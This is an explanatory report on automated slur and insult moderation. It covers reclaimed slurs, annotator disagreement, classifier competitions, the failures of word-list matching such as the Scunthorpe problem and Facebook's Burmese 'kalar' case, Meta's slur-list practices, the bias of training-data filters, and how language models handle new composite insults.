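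Only one of the five posts in the June decision was in English. In 2024, the Board had asked Meta to publish its internal checks on the accuracy of reviewers and automated systems, in a form that allows comparison across languages. Meta says it has launched a first version of a new measurement system, but it had not shared any data by the time of the decision.

### How far members of one community disagree

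If outsiders misread reclaimed slurs, an obvious remedy is to ask insiders. Chance and colleagues tested this. They gathered about 12,000 posts from Twitter (now X), added examples from existing hate-speech collections, and chose 100 texts for each of three slurs (the f-word, the b-word and the n-word). Six to nine people labelled each set, all from a community that has reclaimed the word.

The annotators said whether each use of a slur was derogatory and, assuming the writer belonged to the targeted group, whether it was pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if the writer belonged to the group, and whether they would if the writer did not.

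The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Researchers consider an alpha of 0.80 high. The percentages are calculated from the study's published counts, excluding blank answers.

| | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Agreement on the kind of reclamation, if any | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Agreement on whether the use was derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
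| Agreement on reporting, if the writer is an insider | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on reporting, if the writer is an outsider | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Answers in favour of reporting, insider | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Answers in favour of reporting, outsider | 56% | 56% | 54% |

For the f-word and the n-word, annotators were about half as likely to want a text reported if a member of the targeted group had written it. But they still disagreed about which texts to report, even when told which group to assume the writer belonged to.

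Some of the disagreement came from the texts. Two people read a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways, because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other as nonsense. Some posts used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for a cigarette.

Interviews with seven of the annotators revealed deeper differences. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they felt it belonged more to cisgender gay men. Another interviewee thought the "-er" spelling of the n-word was a stronger sign of malice than the "-a" spelling. Most of the annotators who worked on the b-word had grown up hearing it as a misogynist insult and encountered reclaimed uses later, at college or online.

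The annotators came from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers and received no training, so the figures don't measure opinion in whole communities. Showing short posts without their context probably lowered agreement as well. Even so, the study is good evidence against treating a handful of insiders' labels as correct. If people with such similar professional backgrounds disagree this much, a different half-dozen could easily produce different labels.

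Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective API's "identity attack" scores, using the average gap between the two:

average gap = (1/n) × Σ |share of annotators who would report the text − Perspective's score|

A text that half the annotators would report and that Perspective scores at 0.9 has a gap of 0.4. The averages were:

| | f-word | b-word | n-word | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
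| Gap if the writer is an insider | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gap if the writer is an outsider | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Perspective gives a text the same score whoever wrote it. For the n-word, its scores were close to what annotators wanted for outsiders and far from what they wanted for insiders. No text with the n-word scored below 0.40. Perspective's score for a woman's cheerful description of herself as "a big black" b-word was 0.55 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if an insider had written it. Perspective also gave low scores to some b-word insults, though most annotators would have reported them if an outsider had written them.

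These gaps are rough because, with six annotators, the share can only move in steps of one-sixth, and because the researchers picked texts that another classifier had rated as either very toxic or not toxic. But the contrast for the n-word is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

### Training classifiers to recognise reclamation

Perspective's developers did not build it to detect reclamation. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which nineteen research teams tried to build systems that detect it. The organisers collected 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022 in Italian, Spanish and English, each containing a term related to LGBTQ+ people. Five native speakers labelled each post as reclaimed or not, and the majority decided. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+.

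In one task, the teams' systems read only the post. In the other, they could also use the short biography from the writer's profile, which was available for Italian and Spanish. The organisers ranked the systems by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the reclaimed and non-reclaimed categories.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labelled as reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
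| Annotator agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Organisers' baseline, post only | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
| Best system, post only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Best system, post and biography | 0.902 | 0.738 | no biographies |

The classifiers could recognise reclaimed uses where the human annotators agreed on them. The winning English system combined a database of reclaimed terms with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. Most other teams adapted smaller models, and the organisers' own small models were hard to beat.

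Some systems were much weaker on reclaimed posts than their average scores suggest. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports an English macro-F1 of 0.62, above the baseline, but this is the average of 0.93 for non-reclaimed posts and only 0.31 for reclaimed ones. The system found about a third of the reclaimed posts, and about 70% of the posts it labelled as reclaimed were not.

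Even the Italian scores may overstate how well the systems work. The organisers had searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find more reclaimed uses, so a classifier could learn to look for those words. Some other terms also predicted the label. In the Italian test posts, playful respellings of one slur appeared only in reclaimed uses, while "trans" appeared in 451 non-reclaimed posts and 5 reclaimed ones. "Trans" is an ordinary description, so many "non-reclaimed" posts contained no slur. The labels have problems too. One English writer says that they use the slur for transgender people only when working on their cars. Kurrek and colleagues would have called this a homonym, but the competition labelled it "reclaimed".

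Adding biographies hardly helped. Across 24 comparisons, including two with the organisers' baselines, they lowered the score 15 times. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest drop about 0.15. Teams with big drops complained that many biographies consisted of phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid". One Spanish writer used a reclaimed slur to announce waking up gayer than ever, but their profile gave only a profession, architect, and a home town.

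Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to make better use of the profiles. They used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge from each post and biography whether the writer seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or support it. They then trained a second model to reproduce those judgements and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. On their development data, the combination scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler classifier. Neither difference was statistically significant. The second model matched DeepSeek's judgements about 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish, but nobody checked those judgements against what the writers would have said about themselves.

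### Should a filter know who is speaking?

The best argument for telling filters who is speaking is that people consider this when they judge slurs. Chance and colleagues' annotators were far more tolerant of slurs used by members of the targeted group, and most theories of reclamation imply that this tolerance is justified. A filter that ignores identity has to treat a Black user's greeting and a racist's taunt alike if the words are the same.

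However, a platform would have to ask for a writer's identity or infer it. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting identity, even to improve moderation, because doing so would support surveillance. The danger is serious when platforms predict sexuality. Bianchi cites a count by ILGA, an international federation of LGBTQ+ organisations, which found that 69 states still criminalised consensual same-sex acts in December 2020. A platform that estimated which of its users were gay would hold a list that some governments could use against them. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and the danger of stereotyping or misclassifying people. They used their labels only to train a model and reported no results about individuals.

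Asking users whether they belong to the group a slur targets avoids guesswork, but if a line in a profile exempted them from the rules on slurs, hostile users would have a reason to lie. Demanding proof would be worse, since many people couldn't supply it safely and some identities can't be documented.

Knowing whether the speaker belongs to the group would not settle whether a slur is derogatory either. Chance and colleagues quote a tweet that uses the f-word to wish death on the people who bought up a singer's concert tickets, as an example of a use that can be derogatory even from an insider. Membership itself can be unclear. The trans interviewee belonged to the LGBTQ+ community but considered the f-word an outsider's word for them. The philosophers Herbert and Kukla note that reclamation movements are often still arguing about who is inside the group.

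The case for inferring identity from profiles is therefore weak. MultiPRIDE didn't test verified identities or long posting histories, which might work better. When Kurrek and colleagues re-read comments with the whole thread and the writer's history, they changed their minds about many of them. But a system that searched every user's history for signs of race or sexuality would be more intrusive than one that read only a biography.

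Less invasive evidence is often available. A post may show that the writer is applying the word to themselves, as in the Greek and German cases. The forum where it appeared can also help, as Saleem found, without requiring a profile of each person. Chance and colleagues discuss letting users choose what they see, but they cite earlier research in which a participant objected that a switch for the n-word would also hide reclaimed uses from African American users.

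Users can also explain themselves when they appeal. The Oversight Board has recommended that Meta let users say that a post falls under an exception and prioritize those appeals for human review. A user could then disclose as much as they wished about one post, and a reviewer could weigh the explanation against the post. The user would still have to wait for a wrongly removed post to be restored. Meta now lets users add context to an appeal, but in its report for the first half of 2025 it was still studying whether it could prioritize those appeals.

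## How word lists match text and where they fail

A word list matches text without regard to who wrote it. Whoever sets one up has to decide how closely the spelling in a post must match an entry.

### From a post to a match

Imagine a vegetarian forum where some members have started to insult meat-eaters as "hams". The moderators put a single entry, "ham", on their list. The software then works through four steps:

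1. It normalises the characters, so that variants of a letter count as the same letter. This usually means turning capitals into small letters. It can also mean stripping accents and converting look-alike symbols.
2. It splits the text into words, in English mostly at spaces and punctuation.
3. It compares the words with the entry. An exact match needs the whole word to be "ham". A stem match cuts off grammatical endings first, so "hams" counts too. A substring match looks for the three letters anywhere, including inside longer words.
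4. If it finds a match, it acts. It may mask the word, block or remove the post, penalise the writer, or pass the post to a moderator.

In the table, each row keeps the rules above it and adds one more.

| Rule | Insult it now catches | Harmless text it now flags |
|---|---|---|
| Exact word | "you ham" | "the soup contains no ham" |
| Ignore capitals | "HAM!" | "West Ham won" |
| Ignore accents | "you hám" | "hàm", Vietnamese for "jaw" |
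| Compare stems | "go home, hams" | "Hamming distance", a measure used in computing |
| Search inside words | "hamface" | "Birmingham", "hamster", "champagne" |

Looser matching rules remove false negatives and add false positives, but not always in equal numbers. Suppose the list contains "ham" and members post 100 insults a month. Whole-word matching finds 70 of them and wrongly flags 30 recipes and football scores, so its precision is 70%. Searching inside words finds 90 insults but wrongly flags another 780 posts about things such as Birmingham and hamsters, which people mention far more often than they call anyone a "hamface". Precision drops to 10%. No matching rule will find the other ten insults, because they don't contain the word in any form ("people like you don't belong in our canteen").

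Disguised spellings are hard to normalise. *Toxic keyword lists and filters in 2025, the definitive guide* (2025), published by Sightengine, a company that sells moderation software, points out that hundreds of characters resemble a Latin "p" or "a". The Greek letter rho and a Cyrillic letter both look like "p", but a computer treats them as different characters. Writers also disguise words by repeating letters, but a filter that collapses repeats would turn "beet" into "bet". Some languages also repeat letters a lot. The guide gives a Hebrew word, meaning "from those who fund him", that has the same letter four times in a row.

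A word list can miss a slur even when nobody has disguised it. According to Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018), more than 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a local system for displaying Burmese, and could not properly show text in Unicode, the international standard. A list stored in one system can miss words typed in the other unless the software converts them first.

Splitting and stemming also depend on the language. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the software has to work out where each word ends. One character in 创造性 ("creativity") can be a sexual word in other contexts, and a filter that skips this step may flag the whole word. Turkish builds long words from regular endings, as in "çiçek" (flower) and "çiçeklerim" (my flowers), so a program can generate the forms by rule. French has many irregular forms, such as "cheval" (horse) and "chevaux" (horses). Moderators can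 add every form to the list by hand, but Sightengine warns that the list then becomes very long and may produce more false positives.

### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Flagging innocent text because it contains an offensive string of letters is now called the Scunthorpe problem. It is common in German, which joins words together. "Staatsexamen" (state examination), for example, contains "sex" because a linking "s" comes before "examen".

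Software that replaces matches instead of blocking them can also garble the text. Filters that replaced "ass" with "butt" turned "classic" into "clbuttic".

Matching only whole words would have avoided the false match on Scunthorpe, but it doesn't help when the innocent word is identical to the listed one. In 2004 school computers in Britain blocked emails advertising the pantomime *Dick Whittington*. In 2008 an American news site that automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" changed the sprinter Tyson Gay's name to "Tyson Homosexual". Matching by sound also produces false matches. That same year, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because "wh" in Māori usually sounds like "f".

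Whakatāne put its name on an allowlist, a set of words the filter lets through even though they match an entry on the word list. This works well for known cases. A developer can search a dictionary for ordinary words that contain an entry, but surnames and the names of villages and products are much harder to collect in advance, so the people affected usually have to complain before the names are added.

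Later filters have had the same problem as the early ones. In April 2021 Facebook took down the official page of Bitche, a town in France, and later apologised. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium said it was renaming a god from the Cthulhu stories largely because automatic filters flagged the old name as containing the n-word.

### Facebook and the Burmese word "kalar"

The best-known case involving a slur comes from Myanmar. In May 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained "kalar", an old word for people of Indian origin that Buddhist nationalists had increasingly used against Muslims. The same string begins several everyday words. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word 'Kalar' in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists "kalar htaing" (chair), "kalar pae" (split pea), "kalar oat" (camel) and "kalarkaar" (curtain). Commentators often say the ban also covered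 the words for chairs and peas.

Strong evidence shows that Facebook removed innocent posts. Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry* reported that Facebook had temporarily barred dozens of users, some for using other words that contain the same sound. One user, Aung Kaung Myat, could not post for 24 hours after telling friends that Facebook was deleting posts containing the slur. Another, named in EFF's *Who Owns a Word?*, was suspended for a joke about eating bean soup while sitting in a chair. Facebook also removed posts by people who had criticised extreme nationalism.

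"Ban" is a less accurate description of the policy. In June 2017, Richard Allan, then a Facebook vice-president, explained in *Hard Questions* (Allan, 2017) that the rule was to remove the word when someone used it to attack a person or group, and to leave harmless uses alone. He admitted that Facebook had recently had "trouble enforcing this policy correctly", blamed the difficulty of understanding context, and said the company had since got it right.

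It is less certain whether software made the mistakes. A user quoted by Global Voices inferred from the results that Facebook was matching the word automatically, but it remains unclear how much of its Burmese moderation the company had automated before 2018. Reviewers who searched for the string without knowing much Burmese could have made many of the same errors.

One user wrote about sitting on a chair, eating split-pea curry and watching an Indian film, to see whether Facebook would delete the post. Facebook did, but the post also contained the word "kalar", so a filter that matched only whole words could have caught it. Another removed post, which read "So if you are a doctor, do you cure people?", is better evidence because in Burmese the verb "cure" followed by a question word produces the same letters as the slur. Nobody who understood the sentence would have removed it, so either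 a program or a person was reacting to the string alone.

The same user suggested checking the words next to each match, so that the filter would allow the words for chairs and split peas. This kind of allowlist would have prevented those errors, but it would not have helped Aung Kaung Myat, who used the listed word itself in order to discuss it.

Facebook also lost local goodwill because of the mistakes. WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* reports that angry users blamed members of the local technology community, who had been helping the company find dangerous content.

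### How Meta uses its lists

In the guidance for its market-based slur lists, Meta tells reviewers to allow a listed word in quotation and self-description. Reviewers are also told to allow it when it has an innocent alternative meaning, when the post discusses how people use it, or when the context is explicitly positive. As written, these exceptions cover both the Burmese word for chair and Aung Kaung Myat's warning to friends.

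Reviewers need enough local knowledge to apply word lists, so the result depends heavily on who receives the post. Meta's software assigns posts to queues by language and region, usually giving more weight to language. For example, the Southern Cone queue takes posts in Spanish from Chile, Uruguay, Argentina and Paraguay, but a post in French from Argentina goes to a French queue.

Separate word lists for each market could easily miss a slur from elsewhere. So if a post contains a word in a different language from the rest of the text, and that word is on another market's list, the software highlights it as a possible violation in every market's queue. The reviewer then at least knows that the word is a slur somewhere, though perhaps not how people there use it.

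Meta described this procedure in August 2022, and the page still had that date four years later. Other documents show that several parts of the procedure have changed.

In 2022 Meta counted a word as a slur if it was "inherently offensive" and people used it to insult others over a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. Its current rules define slurs as words that inherently create "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", often because of their links to historical discrimination, oppression and violence. An earlier version of those rules added that slurs do this even when the person addressed doesn't belong to the targeted group, but Meta has since removed that sentence.

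Meta now audits its word lists more often, at least in principle. It says in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) that it reviews the lists every year and again around elections and crises, but it told the Oversight Board that the frequency depends on how it allocates resources. Meta has also agreed to consult outside groups earlier in the process. By its report for the second half of 2025, it had asked partner organisations in high-risk countries to suggest terms, but had not finished the audit or updated its public explanation.

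The same report shows that a word can have a status between listed and unlisted. The Board had asked Meta to add a disputed Polish word for Black people to its slur list. Meta instead decided to treat it as a "proxy term", a word that stands for a protected group. Posts that attack people referred to by the word break the rules, but the word alone doesn't. This seems a sensible compromise for a word whose offensiveness Polish speakers still argue about, although a reviewer has to read the whole sentence to apply it.

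In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely less on software to find hateful conduct and more on user reports, except in countries in crisis. Automatic removal has continued in some places. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes how Meta's system removed a comment because it contained a word on the slur list for Swahili markets, which the company later withdrew. Meta had switched the system on in Kenya well ahead of the 2027 elections. The Board called the slur list "essentially a banned word list". That description fits this case, since the software removed the comment because of the word, and the moderator who rejected the user's appeal also didn't consider the political argument the user was making.

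Human reviewers are also becoming scarcer. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years (Meta, 2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that employees complained in November that the new systems missed nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. These figures are averages, and Meta's statement gave no breakdown by language, so they don't show how well the systems handle nuance outside English or how often reviewers with local knowledge still see a post that contains a listed slur.

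### Public lists and the text that trains AI

Smaller operators can't maintain lists for every market, so many start from a published list. The picture agency Shutterstock put its own on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The company used the English version, which has 403 entries, to keep embarrassing suggestions out of its search box. That version consists mainly of sexual terms and, as Sightengine notes, contains almost nothing related to hate speech. One entry, "barely legal", also has non-sexual uses, such as describing a tax scheme. Other public lists come from academic researchers and from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Coverage outside English is often thin. One open list for Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, has only 97 words and lacks some of their variants.

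The most ambitious multilingual collection is Toxicity-200, which Meta's translation researchers released in 2022 with a system called No Language Left Behind. It covers 200 languages and includes profanity, insults, hateful terms and sexual vocabulary. The researchers wanted to detect "added toxicity", which occurs when a translation contains a listed term but the original doesn't. A crude list works well for this because an original sentence about sex or insults will probably match too, so the comparison cancels out much of the error that comes from the topic.

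Shutterstock's list ended up doing a job for which it was much less suitable. In 2019 Google researchers built C4, a huge collection of web text, to train a language model called T5. They dropped every page that contained any word on the list. Since one match was enough, long pages were at greater risk. If each word has a chance p of matching innocently, and the matches are independent, the chance of losing a harmless page of n words is:

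1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a word list matches innocent text once per 10,000 words on average, a filter that removes any page with a match will remove about 1% of innocent 100-word pages and 39% of innocent 5,000-word pages.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages that the word list removed from C4 into clusters by topic. Only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also estimated each page's dialect automatically. The word list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Automatic dialect labels are rough, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A model trained on C4 therefore had fewer examples of how some groups write.

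Later public collections used other methods. For RefinedWeb (2023), Penedo and colleagues screened web addresses instead of page text. They blocked some strings anywhere in an address, other words only as whole words, and milder words only if at least two appeared. FineWeb (2024) also filtered out adult sites by address. For Dolma (2024), researchers trained small classifiers on comments that people had labelled as toxic. Leading AI companies publish much less about their own filtering, so these open collections may not be typical.

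Replacing the list doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In the comparison by Stranisci and colleagues, a language-model filter also flagged sentences about transgender people far more often than those about cisgender people.

### Why operators still use lists

Word lists take little computing power to run. A standard search method, the Aho–Corasick algorithm, finds every entry in a single pass through the text, so checking for 10,000 entries takes little longer than checking for ten. A small forum can set up a list in an afternoon without collecting thousands of labelled examples.

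Word lists are also easy to inspect. A moderator who can see which entry matched can treat "stupid" differently from a racial slur, whereas a classifier's score of 0.83 comes with no explanation. Users and researchers benefit only if the operator publishes the list or at least tells people which word caused a removal.

Updating a list takes minutes. If a new insult spreads during an election, moderators can add it the same day, whereas a classifier may need fresh examples and another round of training. But abusers can adapt just as quickly. Global Voices compares keyword censorship on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat to a game of cat and mouse, in which users keep switching to new words or spellings. Quick updates also make it easier to add a word before checking how people use it.

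Sightengine recommends combining lists with trained models, partly because a list with good normalising rules can catch disguised words that models miss. The advice is reasonable, though the company sells such combinations. Researchers also use lists to collect examples for training classifiers.

The matching rule should depend on what happens after a match. Loose matching is tolerable when the software only queues posts for people to read, because a moderator can quickly dismiss a flagged post about Birmingham. Software that removes posts automatically needs strict matching and a short list of words that have hardly any innocent use. Even then, it will delete posts by people who quote those words to report abuse.

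## Insults built from several words

A word list contains only the insults its editors have already come across, and people can easily make new ones out of old words. A compound joins whole words, as in "toothpaste". A blend drops some letters, so that "friend" and "enemy" become "frenemy". An affixed form adds a prefix or suffix, such as "pseudo-" in "pseudo-intellectual". An insulting phrase, such as "waste of space", combines words by the ordinary rules of grammar. The borders between these types are not sharp, partly because spelling varies. English speakers usually write "booze hound" with a space, while German speakers write their equivalent, "Schnapsdrossel", as one word.

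For a filter, it matters more whether any of the parts is offensive by itself.

| | With an offensive part | With harmless parts only |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | "dumbass" | "keyboard warrior" |
| Blend | "neanderfuck" | "incel", from "involuntary celibate" |
| Affixed form | "shitty" | "pseudo-intellectual" |
| Phrase | "piece of shit" | "waste of space" |

A filter that searches inside words can catch most insults that have an offensive part, though it will also flag some harmless place names. It will miss insults with no offensive part unless someone has listed the whole expression. Some of these are slurs, including one for South Asians that joins the name of a dish to a word for someone who munches it, neither of which would be on a sensible word list.

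### How many insults a few parts can make

In 2022 Colin Morris measured how freely English speakers combine word parts into insults. The linguistics blog Language Log reproduces much of the study in *Compound pejoratives*. Morris took about 70 first parts, such as "butt-" and "dog-", and about 70 second parts, such as "-face" and "-waffle", from the derogatory terms in Wiktionary, which gave about 4,800 possible combinations. Morris counted the Reddit comments from 2006 to 2020 that contained each one. More than half of the combinations appeared at least once. "Dumbass" appeared in 3.6 million comments, while 444 combinations, including "pukebird" and "sleazenozzle", appeared in only one.

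Wiktionary had an entry for every combination that appeared in more than 10,000 comments, so a list based on it would catch the most common insults but miss some that people had used thousands of times. One of these was "assbag", which appeared in 6,883 comments. An administrator had deleted its entry in 2009 as "fatuous".

New parts make the problem worse. Morris's full grid had 66 first parts and 73 second parts, so every new first part adds 73 possible insults. A politician's name can be a first part, and Reddit users had combined "Trump-" with 64 of the 73 second parts.

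An editor could store the 139 parts instead and let the software combine them, but the software would flag innocent words. Morris's grid produced "dogpile" and "spitballs". It also produced 3,200 hits for "assass", which the linguist Mark Liberman traces mostly to fans shortening the name of the video game *Assassin's Creed*. An editor also can't easily guess which combinations will catch on. "Butthead" is common and "asshead" is rare, though their first parts mean the same thing.

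Morris called the parts "affixes", but a commenter on Language Log objected that most of them are ordinary words, which makes the results compounds. A blend can still produce a real suffix, as "incel" did. Incels are men in misogynistic online communities who blame women and society for their lack of sexual partners. They detached the ending of "incel" and now add "-cel" to almost anything. A "gymcel" copes by working out, a "wristcel" blames thin wrists, and a "ricecel" is an incel of East or Southeast Asian descent. They use "-mog" in the same way to mean dominating someone, so a taller man "heightmogs" a shorter one.

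Klein and Golbeck (2024), in *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities*, analysed 9.2 million posts written by 122,079 users on five forums between 2016 and 2023. They identified 64 frequent words and word parts specific to incels, and judged 46 dehumanising, 17 racist and 17 misogynistic, with some in more than one category. They also quote a conversation in which a user complains that the forum has no proper insult for Latino incels. Others reply with suggestions, most of them a food followed by "-cel". Klein and Golbeck say that coining such words earns members recognition from the group.

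No list of whole words could have covered the suggestions in that conversation. A list that contained "-cel" would have caught them, but it would also match "cancel" and "parcel". Members also use many of these words about themselves, and Klein and Golbeck warn that the vocabulary alone doesn't show that someone has become radicalised.

### German insults with harmless parts

Wiegand, Wolf and Ruppenhofer (2019), in *Detecting Derogatory Compounds*, were the first to try to detect derogatory noun compounds automatically. They worked on German, where such compounds are common. In a standard test set of German posts, 39% of the abusive posts with a derogatory expression contained a derogatory compound. Of the derogatory compounds, 58% had no derogatory part, and the researchers concentrated on these because existing lists of insults can find most of the others.

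Dictionaries are little help. Wiktionary had entries for 97% of the single derogatory words in an earlier lexicon, but for fewer than 17% of the derogatory compounds that Wiegand and colleagues collected. The comparison isn't exact, because the single words were originally English and the compounds German, but the difference in language could hardly explain a gap of 80 percentage points.

A noun compound has a head, which normally names the kind of thing, and a modifier, which narrows it down. In "fox hound", "hound" is the head and "fox" the modifier. The researchers took German compounds from websites that collect insults, leaving out ambiguous ones such as "Colatrinker" (cola drinker). They then added other compounds with the same heads from a very large collection of web text, until each head had 20 compounds. For example, they grouped "booze hound" with "fox hound" and "stag hound".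 This gave 3,500 compounds with 175 heads. Only 382 of the compounds (11%) were derogatory. Two annotators who labelled the same 600 compounds reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61, so the labels are reasonable but open to dispute.

The researchers then looked for signs of an insult that a program could detect without labelled examples. One of them, which they call COMCON, relies on the fact that insults often join things that have little to do with each other:

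COMCON = mentions of the compound / sentences in which its parts appear separately

Suppose "booze hound" appears 300 times in a collection of text, and "booze" and "hound" appear separately in the same sentence 10 times. Dividing the first count by the second gives a ratio of 30. "Landowner" might appear 3,000 times, but people often mention land and owners together, say in 6,000 sentences, so its ratio is only 0.5. Compounds with higher ratios are more suspicious.

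The other signs depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program calculates for a word from the words that tend to appear around it, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. The program ranked the compounds separately by how closely they resembled negative words and names of professions, which refer to people, as insults must. It also looked for the compounds that differed most from others with the same head. The table shows the share of derogatory compounds near the top of each ranking.

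| Ranking | Top 25 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 12% | 10% |
| COMCON | 19% | 26% |
| Resembles professions | 50% | 40% |
| Odd one out | 60% | 38% |
| Resembles negative words | 72% | 58% |
| All four combined | 80% | 68% |
| Combined, then re-ranked by similarity | 100% | 82% |

COMCON was better than chance but weak by itself, probably because many harmless compounds, such as "spirit bear", also join unrelated things. The re-ranking worked well because the insults near the top resembled one another, while the harmless compounds there had little in common.

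Finally, the program treated the top 50 compounds as insults and the bottom 500 as harmless, then spread those labels to similar compounds. This gave an F1 of 73.5, compared with 74.7 for the best classifier trained on labelled compounds and 63.3 for one trained on single insulting words. The automatic method still relied slightly on human labels, because the researchers chose some of its settings to match the share of insults in their data.

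They also tested which part of a compound a classifier should judge:

| What the classifier judged | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole compound | 74.7 |
| The whole compound, head and modifier together | 69.0 |
| The modifier | 60.2 |
| The head | 57.0 |
| The sequence of letters | 54.5 |

Judging the whole compound worked best because its embedding reflects how people use it. Writers use "booze hound" about people they look down on, which the separate histories of "booze" and "hound" wouldn't reveal. The head scored low partly because of the dataset's design. All 20 compounds in a group have the same head, and on average only about two are insults, so a classifier that considers only the head can't tell them apart. Heads such as "-face" would probably be more useful on a real platform. The modifier's low score is better evidence that the parts are a poor guide to whether a compound is an insult.

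A program can calculate an embedding for a compound only if people have already used it often enough. Even with 30 billion words of text, Wiegand and colleagues got embeddings for only 60% of their compounds. When they estimated the missing embeddings from the compounds' parts, F1 rose by about one point. The method therefore suits established insults, while new ones still have to be judged by their parts.

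### How neural models read an unfamiliar word

Modern language models can process a compound they have never encountered because their software splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, explain how this works in BERT, an influential language model from Google:

1. Before training, an algorithm builds a fixed vocabulary of frequent words and word fragments.
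2. The software keeps a word whole if it is in the vocabulary, as "stabilize" is. It splits any other word into pieces that are, so "tribalize" becomes "tribal" and "ize".
3. The model turns each piece into numbers and combines them with one another and with the rest of the sentence.

A model can still have learned the meaning of a split word as a unit if the word was common in the training text. BERT's vocabulary splits "mobilize" into "mob", "ili" and "ze", but the word appears thousands of times in Wikipedia, so the split does little harm. With a rare word, the model has to infer the meaning from the pieces, and a bad split can lead to the wrong meaning. "Superbizarre" is a negative word, but BERT's software attaches the "b" to "super", which makes the word look related to "superb".

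Hofmann and colleagues tested whether splitting words at meaningful boundaries helps models guess from a single word whether it came from favourable or unfavourable Amazon reviews. It raised F1 from 62.4 to 63.9. The improvement was larger when the models guessed a word's topic, and it came from the rarer words. It is still unclear whether better splitting helps in general. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) describes conflicting results from different languages and kinds of model.

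Blends are harder than compounds because some of the letters are missing. Pinter, Jacobs and Eisenstein (2020), in *Will it Unblend?*, took new words from the *New York Times*, including blends such as "hatriotism" (hate disguised as patriotism) and compounds such as "quizmaker". They compared BERT's representation of each word with its representation of the original words in the same sentence. The two were very similar for compounds but much less so for blends. When they removed letters from the compounds to make artificial blends, the similarity dropped, so the missing letters were the main cause. Splitting the blends in the right places hardly helped.

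Later models appear to put the pieces back together quite well. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that language models combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word, mostly in their early and middle layers, even when the word is misspelled, arbitrarily split or outside the vocabulary. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found the same two-stage process in twelve models, all of which completed it within the first ten layers.

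A model can correctly identify the parts of a compound and still miss the insult, as with "keyboard warrior", where neither word is insulting by itself. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) presents 10,000 new compounds created for testing models, on the assumption that people would understand them from their parts, so that "zoodough" would be dough used in a zoo. That assumption is fair for most compounds, but someone who hears "oxygen thief" for the first time has to work out that the target supposedly isn't worth the air they breathe.

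### Tests of large language models on new words

Few researchers have tested large language models on new composite insults, but several have tested them on other new words. Georgiou (2025), in *Can AI mimic the human ability to define neologisms?*, invented 30 Greek words and asked 30 native speakers and ChatGPT to choose among three definitions of each. ChatGPT chose the most popular human answer for 9 of 10 blends and 8 of 10 affixed words, but for only 3 of 10 compounds, which is about what guessing would achieve. This seems to contradict the work on BERT, where blends were the problem. However, the study had only ten words of each kind, and the speakers barely agreed with one another, so many words had no clear human answer for ChatGPT to match.

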